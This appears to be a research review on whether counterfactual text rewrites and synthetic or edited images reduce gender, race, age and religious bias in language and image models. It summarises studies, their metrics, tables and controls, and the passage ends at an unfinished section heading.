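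The model scored 86.7 out of 100 on a common measure of overlap with human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based tools. All three scores are high partly because a rewrite keeps most of the original words. The difference is clearer in a sentence about a woman who bends to kiss "her friends cheek". The model wrote "his friends cheek", one of the tools wrote "him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. The model can also handle less direct clues. When it changed an eleven-year-old narrator's age to twenty, it also changed "most boys my age" to "most men my age".

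But the model can write fluent text that is false. It turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor who lived in Buckingham Palace and considered marrying Albert. Qian and colleagues accept such inventions for research on bias, but warn against using the method where facts matter, such as in training a misinformation detector. The model also depends on the categories its makers chose. Its racial groups come from the US census, which counts Arab people as white, so it has no separate category for them.

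Developers can now use a general language model to rewrite examples. Parihar and colleagues first swap the gendered words, then use Llama 3 8B to rephrase the result and add context. The sentence about Laura might become "Anthony, a skilled engineer at a small software firm, taught himself to code and won his boss's praise." The rephrased copy reads more naturally but differs from the original in more than gender, so a model trained on both may also learn from the added details.

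They then remove the copies that the model they want to correct finds most ambiguous. They generate several rewrites of each sentence, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

SE = −(1/C) × sum over j of log pⱼ

where C is the number of groups and pⱼ is the probability of meaning j. If all the rewrites mean the same thing, SE is zero. If they divide equally between two meanings, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The team drops a set share of the sentences with the highest scores, such as 30%. This can remove confusing text, but a clear statement about King Victor could still pass.

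### Checking whether a swap makes sense

Görge and colleagues check for falsehoods more directly. Their program skips any sentence that contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a word such as "president", "mayor", "election" or "war". A language model chooses most of the replacement words, and they use a second prompt to check whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually correct. The first check prevents false statements about history, but it leaves the gender balance of sentences about presidents and mayors unchanged.

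*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a similar process for writing test questions rather than training data. A language model adds the same description to two people with as few edits as possible, and a second prompt filters out results that are biologically impossible or that contradict a person's age or family role.

Such checks can exclude people. Görge and colleagues label "The man is pregnant" invalid in one of their prompt's examples, although some transgender men become pregnant. To include transgender people, Qian and colleagues instead kept rewrites that changed a person's gender but not the references to their body.

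### A test with gender, age and religion

Görge and colleagues compared simple one-sided swapping with their checked method on Small Heap, the text sample they had audited. The simple method changes each eligible sentence with probability one half and picks replacement words at random. One person then judged 100 sentences for each characteristic. A decision counted as correct if the method made a good swap or rightly left the sentence unchanged.

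| Characteristic | Method | Sentences changed | Cut in representation bias | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 190,000 (38%) | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Checked | 80,000 (16%) | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Simple | 18,000 (34%) | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Checked | 1,300 (2%) | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Simple | 6,100 (30%) | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Checked | 1,200 (6%) | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the checked method changed fewer than half as many sentences as simple swapping but cut the bias more, probably because simple swapping went too far. Turning about 178,000 male words into female ones would have made the numbers of male and female words equal, but simple swapping changed nearly 190,000 sentences, each with at least one male word. The checked method estimates how many swaps it needs.

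For age and religion, a developer has to choose between a more balanced corpus full of bad sentences and a more accurate one that is almost as skewed as before. The checked method's 78% for age may also include many sentences it correctly declined to change, since it changed so few. With only 100 judgements by one person, each percentage could be wrong by up to about ten points through chance alone.

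The difference arises mainly because English speakers mention gender all the time, even when it is irrelevant. "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he". People seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters, so the rest of the sentence usually depends on it. One news item in the corpus reports that a Catholic school in Clintonville fired a teacher after an obituary named her female partner. The simple method changed "Catholic" to "muni" and the checked method changed it to "Hindu", so both versions accuse a school that may not exist. The checked method also turned a Lutheran credit union into a Jewish one.

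Age and religious terms also lack the neat pairs that gender terms have. To change the age group, the simple method replaced "children" with "midlevels". Even the prompt that guides the checked method gives "Jewish monk" as a recommended replacement for a Buddhist monk, which is grammatical but doesn't describe ordinary Jewish practice.

### Editing pictures

Images have no pronouns to swap, so developers use an image generator to change the person. In a method called inpainting, they mark an area, such as the face and body, and the generator fills it with a new person who matches a written description and fits the surroundings. The background stays the same, but the new person may also differ in expression, age or style of dress.

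In text-guided editing, a developer gives an image model a picture and an instruction such as "make the engineer a woman". Many of these models add noise to the picture, then remove it while following the text. The engineer may still look like a man if the model adds too little noise, while too much can also change the workshop behind him.

A third method uses the generator's internal space. Some generators turn a list of numbers, z, into a picture, and similar lists give similar pictures. A developer can train a classifier to find the direction n that separates pictures of men from pictures of women, then move a picture along it:

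z′ = z + αn

The number α sets how far to move. *Generative Counterfactual Augmentation for Bias Mitigation* (Uwaeze, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to change the apparent age or sex of the patient in a chest X-ray while trying to preserve signs of disease. The direction can also include other traits that are more common in that group in the data. If the women in a photo collection smile more than the men, moving towards "woman" may add a smile.

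Keeping the background fixed is worthwhile because backgrounds can be correlated with the gender of the people in a photograph. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and Hall (2023) found this correlation in COCO, so they made gender-balanced sets by editing only the person's gender.

However, editing can create a new correlation. Generated skin may be unusually smooth, or there may be a faint seam around the new person. If a developer only edits men into women, these traces appear only in pictures of women, and a model may learn to associate them with women. Also editing some men into other men, and some women into other women, would spread the traces across both groups.

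Developers often check an edit by testing whether a classifier assigns the edited example to the intended group. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues show how this check can mislead. They used brain scans of 2,002 simulated people, so they could produce the exact image a perfect edit would give. The edit was a small change to the shape of one brain region, not a change of sex or age.

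Let d be the pixel changes that a perfect edit makes and e the changes that the model actually made. The team measured effectiveness (E) and unwanted change (A) as

E = (e · d) / |d|²

A = √( |e|² − E²|d|² )

If a perfect edit would change one pixel by 10, and the model changes it by 9 and another pixel by 2, effectiveness is 0.9 (1 is ideal) and unwanted change is 2. By these measures, the model HVAE generally did better than MACAW, which altered areas throughout the brain. Yet the classifier detected the intended change in 98.0% of MACAW's pictures and only 83.9% of HVAE's. Photographs of real people have no perfect edit to compare against, so a developer who relies on a classifier could unknowingly choose the worse editor.

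### Can a person's race or gender change while all else stays the same?

Some critics think the idea of a counterfactual example is confused even when the editing is flawless. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that the expectations and treatment women meet in a society are part of what being a woman there means, not effects of a separate property called sex. If so, nobody can change a person's sex and keep all the other facts of their life fixed, because some of those facts would have to change too. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that people who use such counterfactuals must first say what race or gender is and which facts stay the same, and that they often don't.

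Swapping gender can change the society a sentence describes as well as the person. One example is "Laura was the first woman on the board, and reporters asked who looked after her children." The swapped version, in which Anthony is the first man on the board, is grammatical, but it implies that only women had served on the board before, and reporters seldom ask fathers that question.

The best reply is that Anthony can be a different, invented person, so CDA does not have to describe what Laura's life would have been like as a man. The developer only has to make a choice about the model, which is that it should treat a man who taught himself to code and a woman who did as equally plausible.

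This reply works when the person's group is incidental to the sentence, but someone has to decide when that is so. Qian and colleagues avoid this decision by weakening every association with a group, harmful or not, because they thought that judging which ones are harmful is often subjective. They acknowledge one case where this causes a problem. Under some definitions, a hateful remark about women is no longer hate speech when its target is changed to men, but the altered copy keeps the original label.

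The copies are also not a substitute for what members of a group write about themselves. The made-up corpus gains 70 women engineers when a program swaps the gender in the men's captions, but the rest of what those captions describe was first written about men.

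## Does training on counterfactual text make language models less biased?

Small language models trained on counterfactual text throughout pretraining score as less biased on the usual tests, at least for gender. The evidence is weaker for larger models fine-tuned on such text after pretraining. When a fine-tuned model scores better, some or all of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than from the counterfactual text.

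### Early results with BERT

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried CDA on BERT Large, a 334-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, and measured gender association in several ways.

In the pronoun test, the model decides whom "she" refers to in a sentence like "The engineer told the client that she would be late." The score is the correlation between how readily the model links "she" to an occupation and women's share of that occupation in US labour statistics. A similar score measures whether the model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". A third test uses real biographies from the web to measure how much the model's success at naming a person's profession depends on whether the person's gender is the usual one for that profession. The last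 test counts the words that the model supplies significantly more often for one gender in templates such as "Maria studied … at college".

| Measure (zero means no association) | Ordinary BERT | With counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Words supplied after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Words supplied after names | 3.4 | 3.1 |

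Accuracy on the underlying tasks hardly changed. But the reduction in bias depended heavily on the measure, and bias did not fall on the biographies, the only test that used real text.

Webster and colleagues also trained a version with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It scored better than the CDA version on pronouns (0.10) and names (0.7), but became less accurate at resolving pronouns in general. Dropout has nothing to do with gender, so a lower bias score after CDA doesn't by itself show that the swaps caused it.

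*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared counterfactual data augmentation and dropout with three other methods. Better bias scores often came with weaker language ability, which made it hard to tell whether a method had removed bias or damaged the model. The methods also worked less consistently for biases other than gender.

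Qian and colleagues got the most encouraging early result when they pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on text altered by their rewriting model. Bias fell substantially and general performance rose slightly. Few researchers did the same, because pretraining even a BERT-style model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor.

### Training from scratch

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery cut the training time to about 30 hours by training BERT-like models on only 100 million words. The corpus includes children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and transcripts of adults talking to children. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped. This enlarged the corpus by 59%, so the copies made up about 37% of the new total.

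They also trained a control model on a corpus enlarged by the same amount with duplicates of random sentences. They compared all the models after the same number of training steps, so a larger corpus did not mean more training.

The model trained on swapped copies learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up, and its bias did not keep growing as it did in the model trained on the original corpus. Slower learning explains little of this improvement, because training on duplicates instead slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little. The duplicates were a necessary control because a model could score as less biased merely by having learned less. Language ability and bias had a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones.

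Rewriting the corpus with a model reduced bias more than simple swaps did, and language scores rose slightly. Trhlik and colleagues ran Qian and colleagues' model over passages of 128 tokens, changing someone's gender in 79.0% of them and someone's race in 5.9%. They did not change ages because those changes produced more errors. The team suggests that the gains came from the rewritten text being more varied, covering race as well as gender, and sometimes having better word order than the original. The team had no control in which a model rewrote the text without changing anyone's group, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

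The same study removed the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers marked as toxic or hateful. This markedly reduced the model's bias and made it slightly worse at language. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt its language ability just as much but did not reduce bias as much. This is more direct evidence for filtering than the correlations between hostile text and prejudiced models.

By contrast, having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences barely reduced bias. The team suspects that Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus, a risk whenever a model trains on another model's output. The instructions may also be to blame, since Llama had to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning, and a stereotype can remain even when it is reworded politely.

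There is some evidence that results from such small models apply to bigger ones. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing remedies to their small model and to BERT, and the resulting changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. That figure probably overstates how closely the small model matches BERT, because its weights are chosen to maximise agreement and there were only a handful of remedies to compare. The team recommends using small models to find promising methods and then confirming them on larger ones.

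### Ruling out luck

The random seed alone can change a model's bias scores, so Trhlik and colleagues repeated their gender-swapping experiment with four seeds. The results were similar each time.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, went much further. They trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their starting values and in the order of the training text. They then trained 25 more models in each of two ways, either continuing to train an existing copy on counterfactual text or starting from scratch with it. The estimated effect of an intervention is

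δ = average bias with the intervention − average bias without it

where each average is over the seeds. To see how uncertain δ is, the team repeatedly draws seeds and test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates it. If δ stays below zero in nearly all the draws, luck is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The estimate is more precise when each altered model starts from one of the original copies, because the comparison can then take account of what the two have in common.

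Sellam and colleagues report that this approach let them measure effects on gender bias that they might have missed with a single model. But training one copy of BERT took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why most studies train one model of each kind.

### The control that fine-tuning needs

Most researchers cannot pretrain a large model, so they fine-tune an existing one on counterfactual text and compare it with the original. Parihar and colleagues did this with five models of up to about a billion parameters. Plain gender swaps lowered BERT's preference for stereotyped sentences from 59.95% to 58.55%, where 50% is ideal, but also cut its score for recognising meaningful sentences from 79.87% to 68.41%. Their rephrased copies lowered the preference for stereotyped sentences to 57.75% and kept the recognition score at 78.67%.

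The rephrased copies clearly did less harm to the model. But the text came from news commentary, and the team did not fine-tune a model on the same commentary without the swaps. Any fine-tuning moves a model towards the style of the new text and can overwrite some of what it learned before. A model fine-tuned on a lot of news may therefore become less likely to reproduce a crude stereotype from an internet forum, even if nobody has changed any pronouns.

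The total change therefore has two parts:

debiased − original = (control − original) + (debiased − control)

The control is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered text. Only the difference between this control and the model fine-tuned on counterfactual text measures the effect of changing the data.

Görge and colleagues included this control when they tested their data on Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. They prepared two debiased versions of their text sample. In both, they removed strongly stereotyped sentences and turned some sentences about men into sentences about women, using either simple swaps or the checked ones that produced fewer errors. They chose a control set of similar size from the unaltered sentences that mention gender. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

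| Version | RedditBias (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | BBQ (ideal 0) | HellaSwag (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.75 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Control | −1.16 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Simple swaps | −1.41 | 63.1% | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Checked swaps | −1.55 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 54.6% |

HellaSwag tests common sense, and the other three test bias. The RedditBias score was 3.2 points closer to zero with the checked swaps than in the original, but it was 3.6 points closer with the control, so the improvement is not evidence that debiasing worked. The control also beat both debiased versions on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and was slightly worse on a fourth bias test, HONEST, which tests for hurtful completions. Results for the two smaller models were mixed.

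### What the swaps did change

A more specific test showed a clear effect. Görge and colleagues had each model complete 20 sentences, such as "The nurse is a …", 100 times each. Half the jobs were stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. They scored the gendered words in the answers with the measure they had used to audit the corpus, on which zero is an even split and 0.5 means all the gendered words are of one gender.

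For male-stereotyped jobs, the skew in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 in the original to 0.03 with checked swaps, while the control stayed at 0.30. For female-stereotyped jobs, however, checked swaps left a skew of 0.24, compared with 0.21 in the original and only 0.10 in the control. With two genders, these scores convert directly into the share of gendered words that were female:

| Version | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Gap (points) |
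|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 71% | 50 |
| Control | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| Simple swaps | 64% | 85% | 21 |
| Checked swaps | 47% | 74% | 27 |

The debiased text made the model write about women more often in both kinds of job. It also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of job, which is the stereotype. The other two models also showed a smaller gap with checked swaps than in the control, at 30 points compared with 55 for Qwen and 36 compared with 53 for the smaller Llama.

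Görge and colleagues call the extra women in female-stereotyped jobs an overcorrection. It follows from swapping in one direction only, since the swaps added women engineers to the training text but no male nurses. The test is narrow, with 20 hand-picked jobs and one reported run of each version. It also can't separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of removing stereotyped sentences. Still, the result was consistent in three models, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the broader benchmarks had not detected it.

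### Why pretraining and fine-tuning gave different results

Trhlik and colleagues found a clear benefit and Görge and colleagues an inconsistent one, but the results are compatible. Trhlik and colleagues trained small models on swapped sentences from the first step, before the models had formed any stereotypes. The Llama and Qwen models that Görge and colleagues used already had stereotypes, and Yahia and colleagues' results suggest that these mostly survive later training.

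The amounts of text also differ greatly. Swapped copies made up more than a third of the small models' corpus. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, ten times over, whereas Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, roughly 80,000 times as much text. The researchers also used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA takes little compute and helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining, which may include stereotypes.

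The swaps also differed, with Trhlik and colleagues swapping in both directions and Görge and colleagues only from men to women. Removing a stereotype from a small fine-tuning set may also do little if the model has already learned it, because removal adds no examples that contradict it. Görge and colleagues suggest that developers identify the stereotypes a model has learned and add examples that counter them.

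The models also differ in type. BERT-like models fill gaps using the words on both sides, while Llama and Qwen write text one token at a time. Trhlik and colleagues say their models can't stand in for text generators. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would need to train one text-generating model on the same swapped text at different stages, with a control at each stage.

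### Do the bias tests measure the right thing?

Trhlik and colleagues' bias score is the average of two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability. StereoSet adds a meaningless option, which gives two scores. SS is how often the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and LMS is how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards a model for doing well on both:

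ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Plain swaps improved BERT's SS in Parihar and colleagues' experiment, but its ICAT fell from 64.0 to 56.7 because the model had become worse at language. They also tested INLP, a more extreme method that strips signals of gender from a model's internal representations. It gave BERT an almost perfect SS of 49.16, but an LMS of 50.25, which means the model could no longer distinguish meaningful text from nonsense. A model that chose at random would get similar scores on both measures and be useless in practice.

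Many of the test items are also faulty. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks of this kind, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and found that it was often unclear what the items were meant to measure. Some pairs don't express a recognisable stereotype, and others differ in more than the group they mention. A score of 50% is ambiguous even when the items are sound, because a model could strongly prefer the stereotype in half of them and its opposite in the rest.

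A test can also be too similar to the training. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued BERT's pretraining on gender-swapped text and reduced its bias between "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. They measured bias from the probabilities the model gave to gendered words in sentences about professions. Training on text in which every "he" has a matching "she" directly brings those probabilities closer together, so the result shows that the training worked as intended, but not how the model would treat a woman's job application.

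Researchers have found no reliable link between such scores and how models behave in use. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two in hundreds of models in 2021 and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Kristian Lum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large language models in 2025. They compared standard tests of gender and occupation with longer outputs of the kind people request, such as bedtime stories and exercises for language learners. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was also least biased in the longer outputs no more often than chance.

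The standard benchmarks can still be useful for comparing two versions of one model, especially when there is a control. But a few points of improvement on CrowS-Pairs are weak evidence that users will notice any difference.

### Counterfactual prompts and rewards

Developers can also use counterfactual data later in training, when a chatbot learns from a reward model's scores. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this on Qwen3 4B. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained on the pairs where it should not.

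They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 conversations that never refer to a person. The model then treated groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reward training made it more helpful and more biased. After that, this model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions from Wang and colleagues' suite that call for equal treatment.

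This happened even though every batch of training data contained both versions of each prompt, so balanced data was not enough. Part of the reason is that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The training method also ranks answers only against other answers to the same prompt, not against answers to the other version. If the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list for men, the chatbot learns to answer them in those different ways.

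Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, all with the same data. The simplest, Response Matching, penalises the model when its predictions for the next token differ between the two prompts. Another, Reward Symmetrization, scores each answer twice and takes the average:

r = ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y is an answer to x, and τ swaps the words that refer to race or gender. An answer that scores well for only one group loses some of its reward. But the average can still be high when the two scores are far apart.

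The most successful remedy compares both sets of answers under a single prompt. If x is the woman's prompt and y′ is an answer to the man's, the gap is

G = average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y′))

Suppose answers written for the woman average 5 points, and those written for the man average 7 after the program changes "he" to "she". The gap of −2 means the man is getting better answers, at least by the reward model's standards. Training pushes this gap, and the matching one for the man's prompt, towards zero. Both averages use the same prompt, so any fixed bonus the reward model gives that prompt cancels out.

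Three language models judged the finished models' open-ended answers. They checked whether the advice stayed the same for both groups, whether the answer assumed equal ability, whether the tone was consistent, and whether the model made needless remarks about race or gender. Ordinary reward training scored lowest on all four criteria. The remedy based on G scored highest and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

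Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where it inserted short phrases about the person's race or gender. A developer who relied on the usual benchmarks would have missed this. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about the person's group, possibly because the reward model scored such commentary highly under both prompts.

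All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. The judges were also language models, so they could share a blind spot with the model they were judging. People can also disagree about whether a person's group should affect an answer, so Demir and colleagues plan to release the prompt pairs without presenting their own labels as the truth.

The largest model in these experiments has eight billion parameters, and no comparable test on a frontier model seems to be public. Frontier models go through far more pretraining and reward training, so the benefit that Trhlik and colleagues found and the growth in bias that Demir and colleagues observed may be larger or smaller in them.

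## Does synthetic image data make image models less biased?

The evidence that synthetic images reduce bias is strongest for classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. It is weaker for models that match images with text, and weakest for image generators. Results for one kind of model are a poor guide to the others because their tasks differ. For example, a pneumonia classifier's output can be checked against a correct diagnosis for each patient, but there is no single correct image for a prompt such as "draw an engineer".

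### Fine-tuning image generators

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on synthetic pictures of varied people. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions and several ages, genders and settings into about 89,000 prompts, and used the newer version, SDXL, to generate a picture for each. They then trained SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures, with captions that either stated the person's ethnicity and gender or omitted both.

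In the test, each model generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender. Another model, BLIP-2, labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in the pictures.

| Model | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Captions state ethnicity and gender | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
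| Captions omit them | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Captions state ethnicity and gender | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| Captions omit them | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

The team measures fairness by dividing one group's share by that of the group the model usually favours, and counts a ratio of 0.8 or more as fair. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ratio of women to men rose from 0.45 to 0.89 with the fuller captions and to 1.57 with the shorter ones. The ratio of 1.57 also counts as fair, even though the model now produced too few men.

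SDXL changed much less. After training on captions that stated gender, it generated no more women than before. This fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that a model may learn little about "engineer" on its own from captions such as "female engineer". SDXL was also trained on its own pictures, so it may have had less to learn from them. But the same captions worked on the older model, so neither explanation is complete.

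The results for skin tone are less reliable than those for gender, because BLIP-2, which labelled the output, agreed with human labels on 99.9% of a sample for gender but only 63.4% for skin tone. By BLIP-2's labels, the mix of skin tones in the fine-tuning pictures strongly affected the output. When the older model was fine-tuned on a smaller set of 35,600 pictures, split equally between the three skin tones, its output was 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark. When the team used only pictures of dark-skinned people, 81% of the output showed dark-skinned people.

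Fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce image quality. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the faces from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 64.1% of the time, and a measure of how well images match their prompts barely changed. The faces may have improved because of the quality of SDXL's images, regardless of who they showed.

### New prompts and newer methods

Esposito and colleagues' results don't separate professions that appeared in the training pictures from those that didn't, so they don't show how widely the change generalises. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) includes sample pictures for styles and contexts outside its training prompts, such as "student with globe". In one example, a score for racial bias fell from 0.48 to 0.10. Selected samples are weak evidence of generalisation, though, and a developer would need average results over many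 unseen prompts.

Age is harder to correct than gender or race, as it was in text. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared several methods on pictures of four occupations and found that fine-tuning worked well for gender and race but poorly for age.

Some recent methods change less of the generator. *LightFair* (2025) adjusts only the text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt. On 16 real users' prompts that were not chosen to concern occupations, the adjusted model produced almost the same pictures as the original. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) steers each picture towards a chosen gender or race as the model removes noise, without retraining. This method needs no synthetic dataset, but anyone who has the model can run it without the steering.

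Developers also need to check whether people see the results as fairer. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, using 21,140 pictures of people at work. It found systematic gender and ethnicity bias, and the standard measures agreed only partly with users' ratings.

### Measuring bias in image-text models

Researchers can test models such as CLIP like a search engine. They enter a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and see who appears in the top K pictures. For a group A,

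Skew(A) = ln (A's share of the top K pictures / A's target share)

The usual score, MaxSkew, measures how far the most overrepresented group exceeds its target share. It is 0 when every group has its target share and 0.69 when the most overrepresented group has twice its target share.

The choice of test pictures can affect this score as much as the model does. Smith and colleagues showed this with a program that matched words in captions and had no information about gender. On ordinary photographs from COCO, it scored 0.29 and CLIP scored 0.28. The program's score reflected COCO's link between gender and background. For example, COCO's sports pictures mostly show men.

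Smith and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP, which scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs but only 0.22 to 0.24 on 7,946 edited pictures that break that link. The version that its developers had debiased using cropped faces scored worst on the originals. The team used the edited pictures only to test models, so their work doesn't show what training on such pictures would do.

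### Training image-text models on counterfactual pictures

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, trained models on synthetic counterfactuals. They used Stable Diffusion to generate sets of near-identical pictures of people in 260 occupations, varying two characteristics within each set. One set might show the same construction worker as a man and as a woman of each of six races. They generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832, about 3%. In a manual check of 100 of the race and gender sets, 97.5% of the pictures matched their captions.

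The team fine-tuned three models, CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA, on 80% of the occupations and tested them on the rest. For combinations of race and gender, CLIP's average MaxSkew fell from 1.02 to 0.77. The test looked at the top 12 pictures for 12 combinations, so an equal split would give each combination one place. The most favoured combination went from roughly 2.8 places to 2.2. ALIP and FLAVA improved by similar amounts. Fine-tuning therefore reduced skew even for new occupations, but most of the skew remained.

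The gains were smaller on real photographs. CLIP's MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender, a set of pictures of people at work, and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, which covers race, age and gender. Its accuracy at recognising objects on ImageNet also fell, from 59.3% to 55.4%. The comparison is with the original CLIP, not with a control fine-tuned on unbalanced synthetic pictures, so the extra training itself may explain some of the reduction in skew.

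Synthetic images can also affect a model's output when they are used as examples in the prompt, without any training. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this with models that write captions. Replacing real example photographs with synthetic ones reduced gender bias in the captions that mentioned gender. But most models also mentioned gender less often, so part of the improvement may come from leaving gender out.

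### When a model learns to spot the editing

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used COCO to test whether models that list the objects in a picture or write captions use traces of editing as a clue to gender. They replaced the people in each photograph with generated men and women, made 30 versions for each gender, and kept the best according to three automatic filters.

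Some models learned from edited pictures alone, while others learned from the original photographs plus a copy of each edited to show the other gender. The table gives results for ResNet-50, one of the models that list objects. The gender ratio measures how unevenly the model guesses "man" and "woman" when the people are blacked out. Leakage measures how much more the model's object lists reveal about a person's gender than the correct lists would.

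| Training pictures | Accuracy | Gender ratio (ideal 1) | Leakage (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Original, rebalanced by repetition | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Original plus edited | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Edited only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Using only edited pictures removed most of the imbalance in the guesses, with almost no loss of accuracy. Mixing edited and unedited pictures kept accuracy high but left a gender ratio of 4.6. To find out why, the team edited a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. Men outnumbered women by 2.3 to one both before and after this editing, so the models' guesses should not have changed.

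| Model | Trained on both: unedited test / edited test | Trained on edited only: unedited test / edited test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| ClipCap | 2.5 / 0.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 1.7 |

The figures are the number of men a model reported for each woman. Models trained on both real and edited pictures reported far more women when the test photographs contained traces of editing. If men also outnumber women by 2.3 to one in the training photographs, about 70% of the real pictures show men and about 70% of the edited copies show women. The combined set is balanced, but a model can still learn to associate traces of editing with women.

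Editing every picture avoids that clue but can damage other details. People who compared the selected edits with the originals judged the objects near the person to be similar only 57% of the time, and their colours 46% of the time. Without the filters, the figures were 9% and 7%.

### Why adding more synthetic pictures doesn't fix this

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that the problem is general. Let Y be what the model should predict, B the person's group, and G whether the picture is real or synthetic. If the real data link Y to B, then however many synthetic pictures a developer adds,

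P(Y given B and G) ≠ P(Y)

Suppose that 90 of 100 men smile in a set of real photographs, but only 10 of 100 women do. Adding 80 synthetic smiling women and 80 synthetic unsmiling men makes half of each gender smile. But every synthetic woman smiles and only a tenth of the real ones do, so a model that can recognise synthetic pictures can use that difference as a shortcut to predict smiling. Adding more synthetic pictures can't remove the link between gender and smiling in the real photographs, because it leaves those photographs unchanged.

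The proof shows that the shortcut exists in the data, but not that a model will use it. A model couldn't use the shortcut if it couldn't tell generated pictures from photographs. Qraitem and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, and newer ones may leave fewer traces.

### Synthetic pictures first, real pictures second

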